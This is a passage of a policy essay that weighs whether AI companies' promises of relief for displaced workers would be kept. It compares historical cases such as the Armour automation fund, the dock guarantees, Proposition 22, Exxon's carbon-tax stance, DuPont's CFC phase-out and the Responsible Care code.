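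Hacker and Pierson explain why the law passed more convincingly than Swenson does. Swenson is right that some firms came to benefit from it. They could subtract Social Security from the pensions they had promised, so every increase in the public benefit saved them money. Hacker and Pierson accept this but point out that it depended partly on later tax laws and union demands. A firm's enthusiasm for Social Security in 1950 is therefore poor evidence of what it wanted in 1935.

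Some later business support for Social Security was also less friendly than it looked. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey, only 17% of executives wanted to repeal the programme, but only 24% wanted to keep it as it was. After the war, the Chamber of Commerce proposed covering all old people in order to get rid of the programme's reserve fund, which it feared would pay for bigger benefits. Hacker and Pierson think this plan would have hobbled Social Security, and they note that the Chamber proposed it only when the political climate seemed to be improving. The plan failed because the Eisenhower administration was not interested.

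A stated preference depends on which alternatives the speaker thinks are likely. An employer in 1935 might have preferred no pension law to Social Security, but Social Security to the Townsend plan, a popular proposal to pay $200 a month to almost everyone over 60. He would have spoken against social insurance in 1925, when no national pension law was in prospect, and for it in 1935. He could have been truthful both times, because only his expectation of what Congress would do had changed.

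Similarly, when an AI company offers 5% of its shares while Senator Sanders proposes to take 50%, the offer shows that the company prefers 5% to 50%, but not whether it prefers 5% to nothing. An outsider would learn more by watching whether the company still makes the offer after the senator's bill has failed.

### The Armour fund

Unions could make employers put their promises in a contract. Armour, a large meatpacker, closed nine plants in the late 1950s as production moved to smaller, highly automated rural plants. Its union contracts covered 35,000 workers in 37 plants in 1956, but only about 14,000 in 26 plants by 1959, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966). In 1959, two unions got Armour to pay $500,000 into an automation fund in a two-year deal that also raised wages. Time reported that the company signed an hour before the old contract ran out, and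 that people regarded the fund as a milestone.

A committee of nine ran the fund, with four members from the company, two from each union and a neutral chairman. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971), the committee's main duties over the next decade were to retrain workers and help them transfer to other Armour plants. The transfers went badly at first, and only three workers moved permanently when the Fort Worth plant closed in 1962. Many people preferred a lump sum to leaving their community, and black workers had added reason to hesitate about moving to all-white rural areas. The committee then let workers try the new plant for a few months, with the right to return and collect their severance pay if they disliked it.

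| Plant | Year of closure | Workers eligible to transfer | Permanent transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth | 1962 | 800 | 3 (0.4%) |
| Sioux City | 1963 | about 1,040 | 183 (18%) |
| Kansas City | 1964 | 1,616 | 182 (11%) |
| Omaha | 1968 | 1,230 | 215 (17%) |

The new rule evidently helped, but more than four-fifths of eligible workers still did not transfer, even though transferring may have been their best option. *Consequences of Plant Closure* (Stern, 1972) used Social Security records to compare workers' earnings before and after a shutdown. Those who looked for local jobs lost a lot of income, and short-term training did not help significantly. Those who transferred to another plant raised their earnings by more than $2,000 a year.

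Most of the help Armour's workers received came from ordinary clauses of their contract. More than two-thirds of the displaced workers took severance pay, which averaged about $2,000. If two-thirds of the 4,700 or so workers in the table took it, Armour paid them over $6 million, or about twelve times the size of the well-known fund. The unions also won 90 days' notice of closures in 1961 and six months' notice in 1967. The notice gave the committee time to find out what jobs were available locally and arrange courses before everyone lost their jobs at once.

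The Bureau concluded that the committee had significantly reduced hardship, although many workers found no job or took one that paid less. When the Omaha plant closed, 1,600 people lost their jobs. About 500 of them transferred or took a pension, and another 500 found local work without claiming unemployment benefits. The unions supported the committee's efforts but thought it had protected only a small share of the workers, and they later campaigned against the closures themselves.

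Bargained retraining has not always achieved even this much. *Rethinking Employee Retraining* (Johnson-Rogers, 2026) examines programmes for American car workers in the 1970s and 1980s. The labour historians who published the essay describe those programmes as a strategy for securing labour peace and union concessions as much as anything else.

### The docks

Dockworkers did better than meatpackers because they had more bargaining power. Armour could close a plant without its unions' consent, but shipping companies could not easily change how dock crews worked without the dockworkers' agreement.

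On the West Coast, the employers' association and the longshoremen's union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960. The union accepted new machinery and gave up rules that had required larger crews or made men handle the same cargo twice. In return, the employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year for five and a half years to fund retirement benefits and guarantee weekly earnings if machines reduced the available work. The employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman because of the changes. Partially registered and casual workers did not get the same protection.

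Trade grew so much in the early 1960s that the employers never had to pay out under the earnings guarantee. When the two sides renewed the agreement in 1966, they put more money into retirement and dropped the guarantee. Shipping containers, which took far fewer men to handle, then began to take over the trade. In 1971 the longshoremen went on strike for 134 days, and their union was still strong enough to win a new pay guarantee in the contract that followed.

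New York's longshoremen reached a similar bargain in 1965, with a lot of help from government. Nearly 40,000 men had at one time competed for about 17,000 jobs there. After a long strike, a mediation board asked the Department of Labor to study the port, and the department recommended that the two sides trade smaller crews for guaranteed income. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the eventual agreement let employers cut crews from 20 men to 17 in two stages. In return, every longshoreman who had worked at least 700 hours in a qualifying year would receive 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work for him. The guarantee survived another strike in 1968, mainly about containers, and rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year.

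### The guaranteed income that failed

President Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan in August 1969. It would have guaranteed a minimum income to every family with children, including families in which a parent worked. A family of four with no other income would have received $1,600 a year. It could have earned $720 without losing any of this, and after that it would have lost 50 cents for each dollar it earned. If the family earned $2,000, it would have received $960, for a total income of $2,960. Payments would have stopped once its earnings reached $3,920, slightly above the poverty line.

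Business groups were divided. Executives led by Joseph Wilson of Xerox had recommended a form of guaranteed income to the governor of New York in 1968. The Committee for Economic Development, which represented large companies, supported Nixon's plan, and so did the National Association of Manufacturers, which had fought Social Security a generation earlier. The Chamber of Commerce campaigned against the plan, warning that it would put millions of working people on welfare.

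Employers had practical reasons to support or oppose a guaranteed income. Taxpayers would have topped up low wages, which suited the firms that paid those wages. But workers with a guaranteed income could also have refused the worst jobs, which worried employers in the South, where wages were lowest.

The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970 and again in 1971, but the Senate never passed it. Conservatives on the Senate Finance Committee objected to paying people who could work. Some liberals thought $1,600 was too little, and the National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, wanted more than three times as much. Nixon gradually lost interest. In 1972 Congress dropped the plan and instead passed a guaranteed income for people who were old, blind or disabled.

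The sociologist Brian Steensland, who wrote a history of Nixon's plan, stresses that Americans distinguished between people they thought deserved help and people they thought did not. The plan would have put working families in the same programme as families on welfare. Steensland argues that the stigma of welfare then spread to the whole programme, including the part for working people, who would have gained the most. Congress was more willing to help old and disabled people because hardly anyone blamed them for not working.

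If Steensland is right, the size of the payment was not the only difficulty, and support from large companies could not remove the stigma. The AI companies' proposals would also combine groups that voters may regard differently. Anthropic's monthly relief payments, for example, would go both to a paralegal who had worked for twenty years and to a graduate who had never had a job. Mass displacement might make voters more sympathetic to both, as the Depression did for people out of work in the 1930s. But an AI company that wanted such payments to become law would have to do more than endorse them, since the 1969 plan failed even with the support of businesses and the president.

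The bill's supporters risked little, because they had asked the government to spend money and none of them had promised to contribute any of their own or to keep lobbying until the bill passed. When it failed, the families who would have benefited had no commitment to hold them to.

### Who could hold the companies to their word

| Case | Counterparty with power | Written and enforceable terms | When times got hard |
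|---|---|---|---|
| Company benefits, 1920s | None at most firms | Written rules, but not enforceable | Many benefits ended; General Electric's funded pension continued |
| Social Security, 1935 | Federal government | A law, with a payroll tax | Passed during a depression and outlasted its opponents |
| Armour fund, 1959 | Two unions | A contract | Severance pay and notice continued as plants closed, but many workers still lost income |
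| West Coast docks, 1960 | One union along the whole coast | A contract | The pay guarantee had lapsed, and the union struck before winning a new one |
| Family Assistance Plan, 1969 | None | None, because the bill failed | Never in force |

Workers fared best where somebody could make the companies pay. A written contract was not enough, because its value depended on what the workers could bargain for. The meatpackers and the longshoremen both had contracts, but the longshoremen got a guaranteed income, while most of the meatpackers got about $2,000 and a few months' notice.

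Unlike these employers, AI companies make products that mostly displace people who work for someone else. If a law firm replaced its paralegals with AI, any union they had would bargain with the law firm, not the AI company. In any case, only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

The difference also weakens the reputational pressure in Moriguchi's model. Kodak's managers were afraid to change the formula of a profit-sharing plan because workers might think the company was breaking a deal. Those workers could have responded by working less hard or joining a union. A paralegal laid off by a law firm can't put that kind of pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither company depends on her work. The AI companies do need the goodwill of their own researchers and their customers, but those customers include the employers who save money by cutting staff.

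In the Depression, employers ran out of money at the same time as their workers lost their jobs, so even well-meaning firms broke their promises. If AI displaces many people, the companies that sell it will probably be earning a lot and could better afford to pay. But if investors lost confidence in an AI company that had promised money for the 2030s, it could go bankrupt before then, while employers went on replacing staff with cheap models from other companies. General Electric's solution would cover that risk too, since a company can pay into an independent trust while it is still doing well.

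Displaced workers have little to offer the AI companies in return for such a payment, but the government has a lot to offer. Anthropic and OpenAI both want it to speed up construction of power lines and other energy infrastructure. New York's employers got smaller crews only by agreeing to guarantee the longshoremen's pay. Congress could strike a similar bargain by granting faster permits only to companies that pay into a fund for displaced workers.

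## What happened when industries helped write the rules for the harm they caused?

If Congress offered AI companies faster permits in exchange for payments into a workers' fund, the companies would want a say in the wording. Other industries have had similar influence over measures to address harm from their own businesses. Ride-hailing firms wrote a law themselves, an oil company endorsed a tax that was never enacted, and a chemical company helped bring about a worldwide ban on one of its best-known products.

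### Proposition 22

In September 2019 California passed AB 5, which made drivers for Uber, Lyft and the food delivery apps employees. The companies kept treating them as independent contractors, and in August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop. By then the companies had drafted their own law, Proposition 22, and put it on the November ballot. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash led a $220 million campaign for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Many Gig Drivers Lack Prop. 22 Health Benefits, Survey Says* (2021), and voters approved it.

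Proposition 22 permanently classified drivers as contractors. In exchange, the companies had to pay them at least 120% of the local minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile, provide accident insurance, and help pay health insurance premiums for those who drove enough hours. Drivers got no overtime, paid sick leave or unemployment insurance. The legislature can amend the law only with a seven-eighths majority.

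The pay guarantee was worth much less than it sounded because it covered only the time between accepting a job and completing it. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers spent about 30% of their shifts waiting or driving back from a job. In Los Angeles, where the minimum wage was $15 at the time of the study, the guarantee therefore covered about 42 minutes of a passenger driver's typical hour, worth $12.60 at the guaranteed rate. It also covered about 16.5 of the roughly 24 miles driven in that hour, worth another $4.95.

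How much she had left depends on how the cost of running her car is calculated. At the federal tax authority's rate of 58.5 cents a mile, the car cost her $14.04, which left about $3.50 an hour of her guaranteed pay. The companies argue that only fuel and maintenance should count, because drivers would own a car anyway. Even at their rate of 30 cents a mile, she would have about $10.35 an hour left, less than 70% of the minimum wage.

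Most passenger drivers earned more than this from fares alone, so the guarantee rarely affected them. Jacobs and colleagues studied two weeks of trips in January 2022 by 1,088 drivers who used an app to track their earnings. Only 5% of Uber's passenger drivers in California received a top-up, compared with 66% of DoorDash couriers and nearly half of Uber Eats couriers. The table shows what the median driver earned per hour of the whole shift, after expenses.

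| | California | Boston, Chicago and Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger drivers, without tips | $7.12 | $10.64 |
| Passenger drivers, with tips | $9.09 | $12.94 |
| Delivery workers, without tips | $5.93 | $0.48 |
| Delivery workers, with tips | $13.62 | $9.87 |

Delivery workers probably gained from Proposition 22, at least compared with having no pay rules. However, the cities compared differ in other ways, and the two weeks studied fell during a Covid wave and may not have been typical.

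Before the vote, the companies' campaign had promised far more. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services' *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California’s minimum wage* publicised a University of California, Riverside, estimate of $25.61 to $27.58 an hour after expenses and waiting time. Jacobs and Reich of Berkeley had predicted in 2019 that the guarantee would be worth $5.64 an hour once they allowed for the benefits that employees get. Both sides had backers with an interest in the answer. The Berkeley Labor Center exists partly to serve working people, and Jacobs and Reich's *The Effects of Proposition 22 on Driver Earnings* was a reply to a Riverside report that Lyft had paid for.

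The companies say that drivers now earn more than $30 an hour. Uber reported a median of $33 an hour, including tips and before expenses, for the time when a driver has a passenger or a delivery in the car. When Jacobs and colleagues adjusted this to include driving to the pick-up, they got $29.20, slightly less than the $32.02 in their own data. The two sides roughly agree about what the apps pay while drivers are busy, but they disagree about whether waiting is work and what a car costs.

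The health benefit reached few people. In a survey of 531 drivers by a group that lobbies for workers, 10% had received it. The companies' own figures are also low. Instacart told The Markup that 11% of its California workers had become eligible and 28% of those had claimed, or about 3% of the workforce (*California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law*, 2024). DoorDash said that 11% of eligible couriers used the benefit in late 2023, but that 80% of its workers had health cover from another source. Having other cover is a fair reason not to use the benefit, but some of that cover is Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, which taxpayers fund instead of the company.

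Drivers who thought a company had underpaid them had trouble finding anyone to handle their complaints. They filed 54 claims about Proposition 22 with the state's labour department, and at least 32 were still open when The Markup reviewed them. After the California Supreme Court upheld the law in July 2024, the department said it could not handle such claims, because it enforces employment law and drivers are not employees. Lyft's lawyers had already asked for claims to be dismissed on those grounds. The attorney general's office can sue companies that break the law systematically, but it does not settle individual complaints. The law also required the mileage rate to be adjusted for inflation each year, but the state treasurer's office failed to publish the new rates for two years, until two drivers noticed and pressed it to do so.

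Customers pay for at least part of the Proposition 22 benefits. Lyft includes 75 cents for them in its fee for each ride, and Uber adds a similar charge. Uber says it has "invested" more than $1 billion in the benefits and that this is more than it collected in fees, but it would not give The Markup a breakdown.

Drivers have since made some progress by other routes. *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) reported in September that the state labour board had recognised a drivers' union. In October, Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million to settle a dispute over how it had classified drivers before Proposition 22 (CBS News, *California, Lyft reach $272.5 million settlement over driver classification dispute*, 2026). The money is for wages and benefits that drivers lost between 2016 and 2020. Proposition 22 prevents them from making the same claim for the years since.

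### Exxon and the carbon tax

ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009. Barack Obama was about to become president and planned a stricter policy, a cap-and-trade system that would limit total emissions and make companies hold permits for them. *Inside Exxon's playbook*, published by Greenpeace's investigative arm, Unearthed, says that Rex Tillerson, then Exxon's chief executive, explicitly presented the tax as an alternative to cap-and-trade. In 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, Tillerson said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". This timing is consistent with Exxon having backed the tax to forestall cap-and-trade.

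But Exxon later returned to the idea. It was a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, a group that campaigns for carbon pricing, and it repeated its support for a carbon tax in 2018, when President Trump was in office and any federal climate law was unlikely. A wish to forestall legislation does not explain that support very well. Exxon was under pressure from investors and climate campaigners, so it probably also wanted legitimacy.

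In May 2021 an undercover reporter for Unearthed, posing as a recruiter, recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist in Washington. McCoy said that a carbon tax was "not going to happen" and that supporting it "gives us a talking point". When the reporter asked whether this made it easier to oppose harsher rules, McCoy nodded. Exxon replied that it was firmly committed to carbon pricing and that McCoy had no part in setting its policies. Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group* reported that the Climate Leadership Council suspended the company anyway.

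Most accounts of the recording leave out McCoy's statement that Exxon would support a bill if lawmakers put one forward, which Axios reported in *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). That statement could be true. A company can prefer a carbon tax to other climate laws and be willing to support one, yet still find the proposal useful mainly because it expects never to pay the tax.

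An oil company can save money by supporting a tax on itself, whether or not its executives like the tax. Suppose the tax would cost the company $2 billion a year but has a 1% chance of passing. Even if that entire chance came from the company's support, the support would cost it only $20 million a year on average. If supporting the tax also makes Congress five percentage points less likely to pass a different rule costing the company $1 billion a year, the company saves $50 million a year on average.

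Exxon spent more than $119 million on federal lobbying from 2011 to 2021. Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee counted the bills that the company and its outside lobbyists named in their quarterly reports over that period. Of the 3,292 entries, 18 concerned carbon pricing and 74 were for lobbying against bills to repeal the company's tax breaks, according to the committee's *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry’s Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021).

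The count is a crude measure because one entry might represent a single email or three months of meetings, and lobbyists have few carbon pricing bills to name if Congress is considering few. The 18 entries also don't show whether Exxon supported or opposed the bills. But a company that wanted a federal carbon tax, which the United States still doesn't have, could have helped legislators write more bills. McCoy described plenty of lobbying on other issues. He said he spoke every week to the office of Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote President Biden needed, and that Exxon wanted to remove tax increases from Biden's infrastructure plan, one of which would have cost it close to $1 billion. Exxon said it had made its position on those taxes public.

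### Tobacco companies and children

Cigarette companies began running programmes against youth smoking in the 1980s, when legislators were considering higher taxes and limits on advertising. Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz examined the industry's internal documents in 2002 and concluded that the companies had started the programmes to prevent such laws, and later researchers have reached the same conclusion.

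*It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris, lists other uses the companies found for the programmes. The programmes won allies among policymakers, gave the companies a defence in court, and drew money away from more effective campaigns that attacked the industry directly.

The tobacco industry ran a campaign that claimed to help parents keep their children from smoking. According to *Harmful Marketing*, it ran the campaign in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people and collected endorsements from doctors and legislators. The industry aimed the campaign at politicians rather than parents, and it allowed those politicians to tell themselves that they didn't need to regulate.

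*Distilling the curriculum* describes how the programmes blamed peer pressure and told children that smoking was for adults. The industry's research had found that this "forbidden fruit" appeal was one reason teenagers tried cigarettes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that studies found the programmes either made no difference or increased youth smoking.

Outsiders can judge these industries' motives with unusual confidence because they can read what executives wrote to each other. They have no comparable access to the AI companies' files, so a similar judgment about OpenAI's or Anthropic's motives would rest on much weaker evidence.

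### Philip Morris and the FDA

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, also supported a law that bound it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the authority. Although the ruling spared Philip Morris from FDA regulation, the company lobbied for that regulation for most of the next decade, while its main competitors lobbied against it. Philip Morris had recently settled lawsuits with nearly every state, and it said it wanted clear and predictable rules.

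The law, passed in 2009, lets the FDA restrict advertising, order changes to cigarettes and review new products before companies sell them, and it makes the tobacco companies pay for this regulation. It also banned most flavoured cigarettes, but it exempted menthol and did not let the agency ban all cigarettes or order companies to remove all the nicotine from them.

People still disagree about whom the law helped. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes, and smaller brands find it harder to catch up if they can't advertise freely or launch new products. On that view, the law was a way to raise rivals' costs. Some health advocates also worried that smokers would take FDA regulation as a sign that cigarettes had become safer. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other supporters thought a regulator with real powers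 was worth the concessions.

Both sides have a point, but the menthol exemption counts against the idea that the law was tailored to Philip Morris, because the leading menthol brand, Newport, belonged to Lorillard, which opposed the bill. The law's effect on health is also hard to isolate. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but it had already been falling for decades. The law clearly gave the FDA powers over Philip Morris that the company could not have taken back if it had changed its mind.

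### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont said it would stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile campaigned against regulation. DuPont later said it had thought it could wait for the science because any damage would be gradual.

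*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which draws partly on interviews with DuPont officials, recounts that American regulators restricted aerosols in the late 1970s and DuPont looked for substitute chemicals. DuPont stopped funding the search in the early 1980s, when scientific estimates of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. The company had little reason to continue because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

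British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted, and that September the company announced its support for international limits. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors, which could have carried on as before under an American law.

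A treaty would also create a market for substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. DuPont hoped one family of these chemicals would replace up to 40% of future CFC demand. At five times the price, selling 40% as much would double its revenue, though the substitutes also cost more to make. CFCs were barely profitable by then. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lacked the technology to make the substitutes.

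DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. In September 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. The following March, a scientific panel reported that ozone loss had already reached the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop all CFC production. The company has since stressed that its announcement came more than two years before governments agreed on a complete phase-out.

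A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had worked out two years earlier where its commercial future lay. A vice-president also urged colleagues to announce first and get most of the public credit.

After that, DuPont lost control of the rules. Congress taxed its windfall profits on CFCs and set limits on some of the substitutes it was counting on. Electronics firms, DuPont's most profitable remaining customers, switched from CFCs to water-based methods for cleaning circuit boards. By 1991, though, DuPont was encouraging the government to speed up the phase-out, and the United States brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995. A case study from the business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's decision with eventually helping the ozone layer heal.

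Maxwell and Briscoe call this an alliance of "the green and the greedy" and think governments should look for more of them. To apply the idea to job displacement, governments would have to find an AI company that earns more when employers keep their staff. A firm that sold tools for nurses might qualify, but developers of general-purpose models profit from the same capabilities that let employers replace people, and they have no obvious substitute to sell.

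### Model bills

Companies can write rules by handing legislators a draft. The best-known source of such drafts is the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared the council's model bills with bills in state legislatures and found that legislators with little experience, time or staff were more likely to copy the model bills. A part-time legislator with one assistant may have no other way to produce a bill on a technical subject.

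*USA Today* and *The Arizona Republic* did a much larger comparison of bills with model legislation in 2019. They reported in a Business Wire announcement that legislators had introduced 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and that more than 2,100 had become law.

State legislatures consider roughly 100,000 bills a year, so the copied bills were only around 1% of the total. Some of the model bills came from think tanks rather than companies or industry groups. About a fifth of the copied bills passed, which is probably close to the usual rate for state bills. But text-matching software misses bills that a lobbyist has reworded, as well as bills in which the industry changed a single definition. And although a match identifies who wrote the text, the legislator may have wanted the same policy anyway.

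### When support led to real rules

| Case | Public position | Legal threat | What the companies did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 22 | Better pay and benefits for contractors | Drivers would become employees | Wrote the measure and spent $220 million | Binding law, with some top-ups, low take-up of health benefits and weak enforcement |
| Exxon | For a carbon tax | Cap-and-trade, then other climate rules | Lobbied far more on its own taxes | No carbon tax |
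| Tobacco youth programmes | Against youth smoking | Taxes and marketing limits | Ran the programmes themselves | No effect, or more smoking |
| Philip Morris | For FDA regulation | Lawsuits; no immediate federal rule | Lobbied for the law for years | A regulator with lasting powers |
| DuPont | For international limits on CFCs | Strict American limits | Backed the treaty and developed substitutes | A worldwide phase-out |

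All of these companies had something to gain, whether the outcome was good or bad, but they differed in whether that gain depended on the protections working. DuPont's did, because it could sell its expensive substitutes only if governments actually restricted CFCs under the treaty. Uber and Lyft gained from the part of Proposition 22 that made drivers contractors, and they would have gained just as much if no driver had ever claimed a health stipend. The tobacco companies got what they wanted from the youth programmes as soon as politicians were reassured.

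The same question applies to an AI company's plan. A company that gave shares to a public fund in return for lighter regulation would benefit immediately, whether or not displaced workers ever received any money. If its permits instead lasted only as long as it kept paying, it would have a reason to continue.

It also mattered who controlled the rules afterwards. DuPont and Philip Morris helped to start regulation that Congress and regulators could later tighten against the companies' wishes. Uber and Lyft wrote a law that the legislature could hardly change and that no agency took responsibility for. The carbon tax Exxon backed was never enacted, so its strictness was never settled.

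However, five cases cannot show how often companies act in good faith, especially when the cases are this well known. Researchers study tobacco because lawsuits made the industry's files public, and Exxon's position became notorious because someone secretly recorded a lobbyist. Suppose 100 companies support rules on themselves, 20 of them insincerely. If half of the insincere companies become famous but only one in twenty of the sincere ones does, the famous cases will be ten insincere companies and four sincere ones. A reader who knew only those cases would think 71% of such companies were insincere, when the true figure was 20%.

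Less famous cases tend to be harder to classify. In 1976 DuPont helped Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, a case Maxwell and Briscoe mention only in passing. Irving Shapiro, who ran DuPont, thought the law was "a lot better" than it would have been if the industry had simply fought it. The agency banned very few chemicals under the law, and Congress had to rewrite it in 2016. But the law gave the government some new authority over chemicals, and without DuPont's help Congress might have passed a stronger law or none at all.

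## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their promises. Researchers have also followed whole groups of companies that made the same promise and compared them with companies that didn't make it. The best-known of these studies is about pollution, because large American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not their owners made any promise.

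### Responsible Care

The share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the reputation of every company in the industry. In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

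The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but they decided by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

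King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of those firms were members, but they owned about a third of the facilities. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the emissions they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

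Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but this second test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results suggest that the code had no visible benefit for members' emissions, but they don't establish that it made them worse.

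The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could still have boasted about its progress. But non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. Anyone who looked only at members would have credited Responsible Care for a trend that was stronger among non-members.

King and Lenox think some firms joined for protection. After an accident, a member could say that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones. More charitably, members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. Responsible Care may also have led campaigners to put more pressure on non-members. If so, it did reduce pollution, but mostly at those companies, and comparing members with non-members would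 count this against it.

The nuclear power industry's safety institute seems to have done better. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice showed the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. However, the industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely.

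The chemical industry later changed its programme, Responsible Care. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to take part in a security programme with third-party verification. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) cites a government report that credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. Outside certification addresses the weakness that King and Lenox identified, but certifying that a company has a management system does not show that it pollutes less. Only a new comparison with non-members could show whether members pollute less.

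### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large US companies promised to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They made the promise through the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives which had said since 1997 that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders.

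*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) looked for signs of change in more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that signed. Many companies updated their governance guidelines in the next two years, but almost none changed how the guidelines described the company's purpose, and most of the updated versions still put shareholders first. Only one company's bylaws included anything relevant about other stakeholders, and no company's guidelines tied directors' pay to how the company treated those stakeholders.

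Shareholders at 26 of the companies proposed measures to put the statement into practice. Every company opposed them, and most said explicitly that signing did not require any changes. The chief executives do not seem to have considered signing a major decision. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) summarises earlier work by Bebchuk and Tallarita, which found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing.

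The companies can argue in their defence that they were describing what they already did. Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* supports this, saying in its introduction that the old wording did not accurately describe how chief executives "endeavor every day to create value for all our stakeholders". If that is right, the companies had no reason to rewrite their guidelines, and nobody can accuse them of breaking a promise to change, but the statement also deserves no credit for their good conduct.

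Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested this defence by checking whether the signatories were already treating stakeholders better than other companies. They compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other public companies, giving most weight to those that resembled the signatories in size, industry and finances. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in a given year. Just over half of the companies in the weighted sample had a violation, which implies rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for the others. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones, and it did not narrow after they signed.

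Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched companies by number of employees instead of market value, which helps answer the objection that large companies have more sites for inspectors to visit. A better objection is that they compared 2018 with 2020, which gave the signatories little time to change and included the start of the pandemic. They got the same result when they compared two years before signing with two years after, but this is still a short period. Many of the violations were also minor. The median penalty for a workplace safety offence was under $10,000, although the law keeps such penalties low even when the harm is serious.

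Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record, and their scores for treatment of employees and communities later improved. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing was a costly signal, though a fuzzy one, because chief executives who sign and then behave badly risk public shame, and those who never believed in the statement are more likely to behave badly.

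Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ESG scores. They think these scores mainly reward companies for disclosing more. Dammann and Lawrence reply that the scores matter as long as investors care about them. For an employee whose company has underpaid her, its record of violations is a better measure than its ESG score. The evidence from Russia is harder to dismiss, because leaving a country costs money, but the difference between signatories and other companies was small, and the statement did not mention Russia or war.

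The two teams could reach different verdicts partly because the statement contained no measurable commitments, so each team had to choose its own measure of whether companies had kept it.

### Inspectors and threats

Some companies keep their voluntary promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when commitments to self-regulation led to better compliance at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

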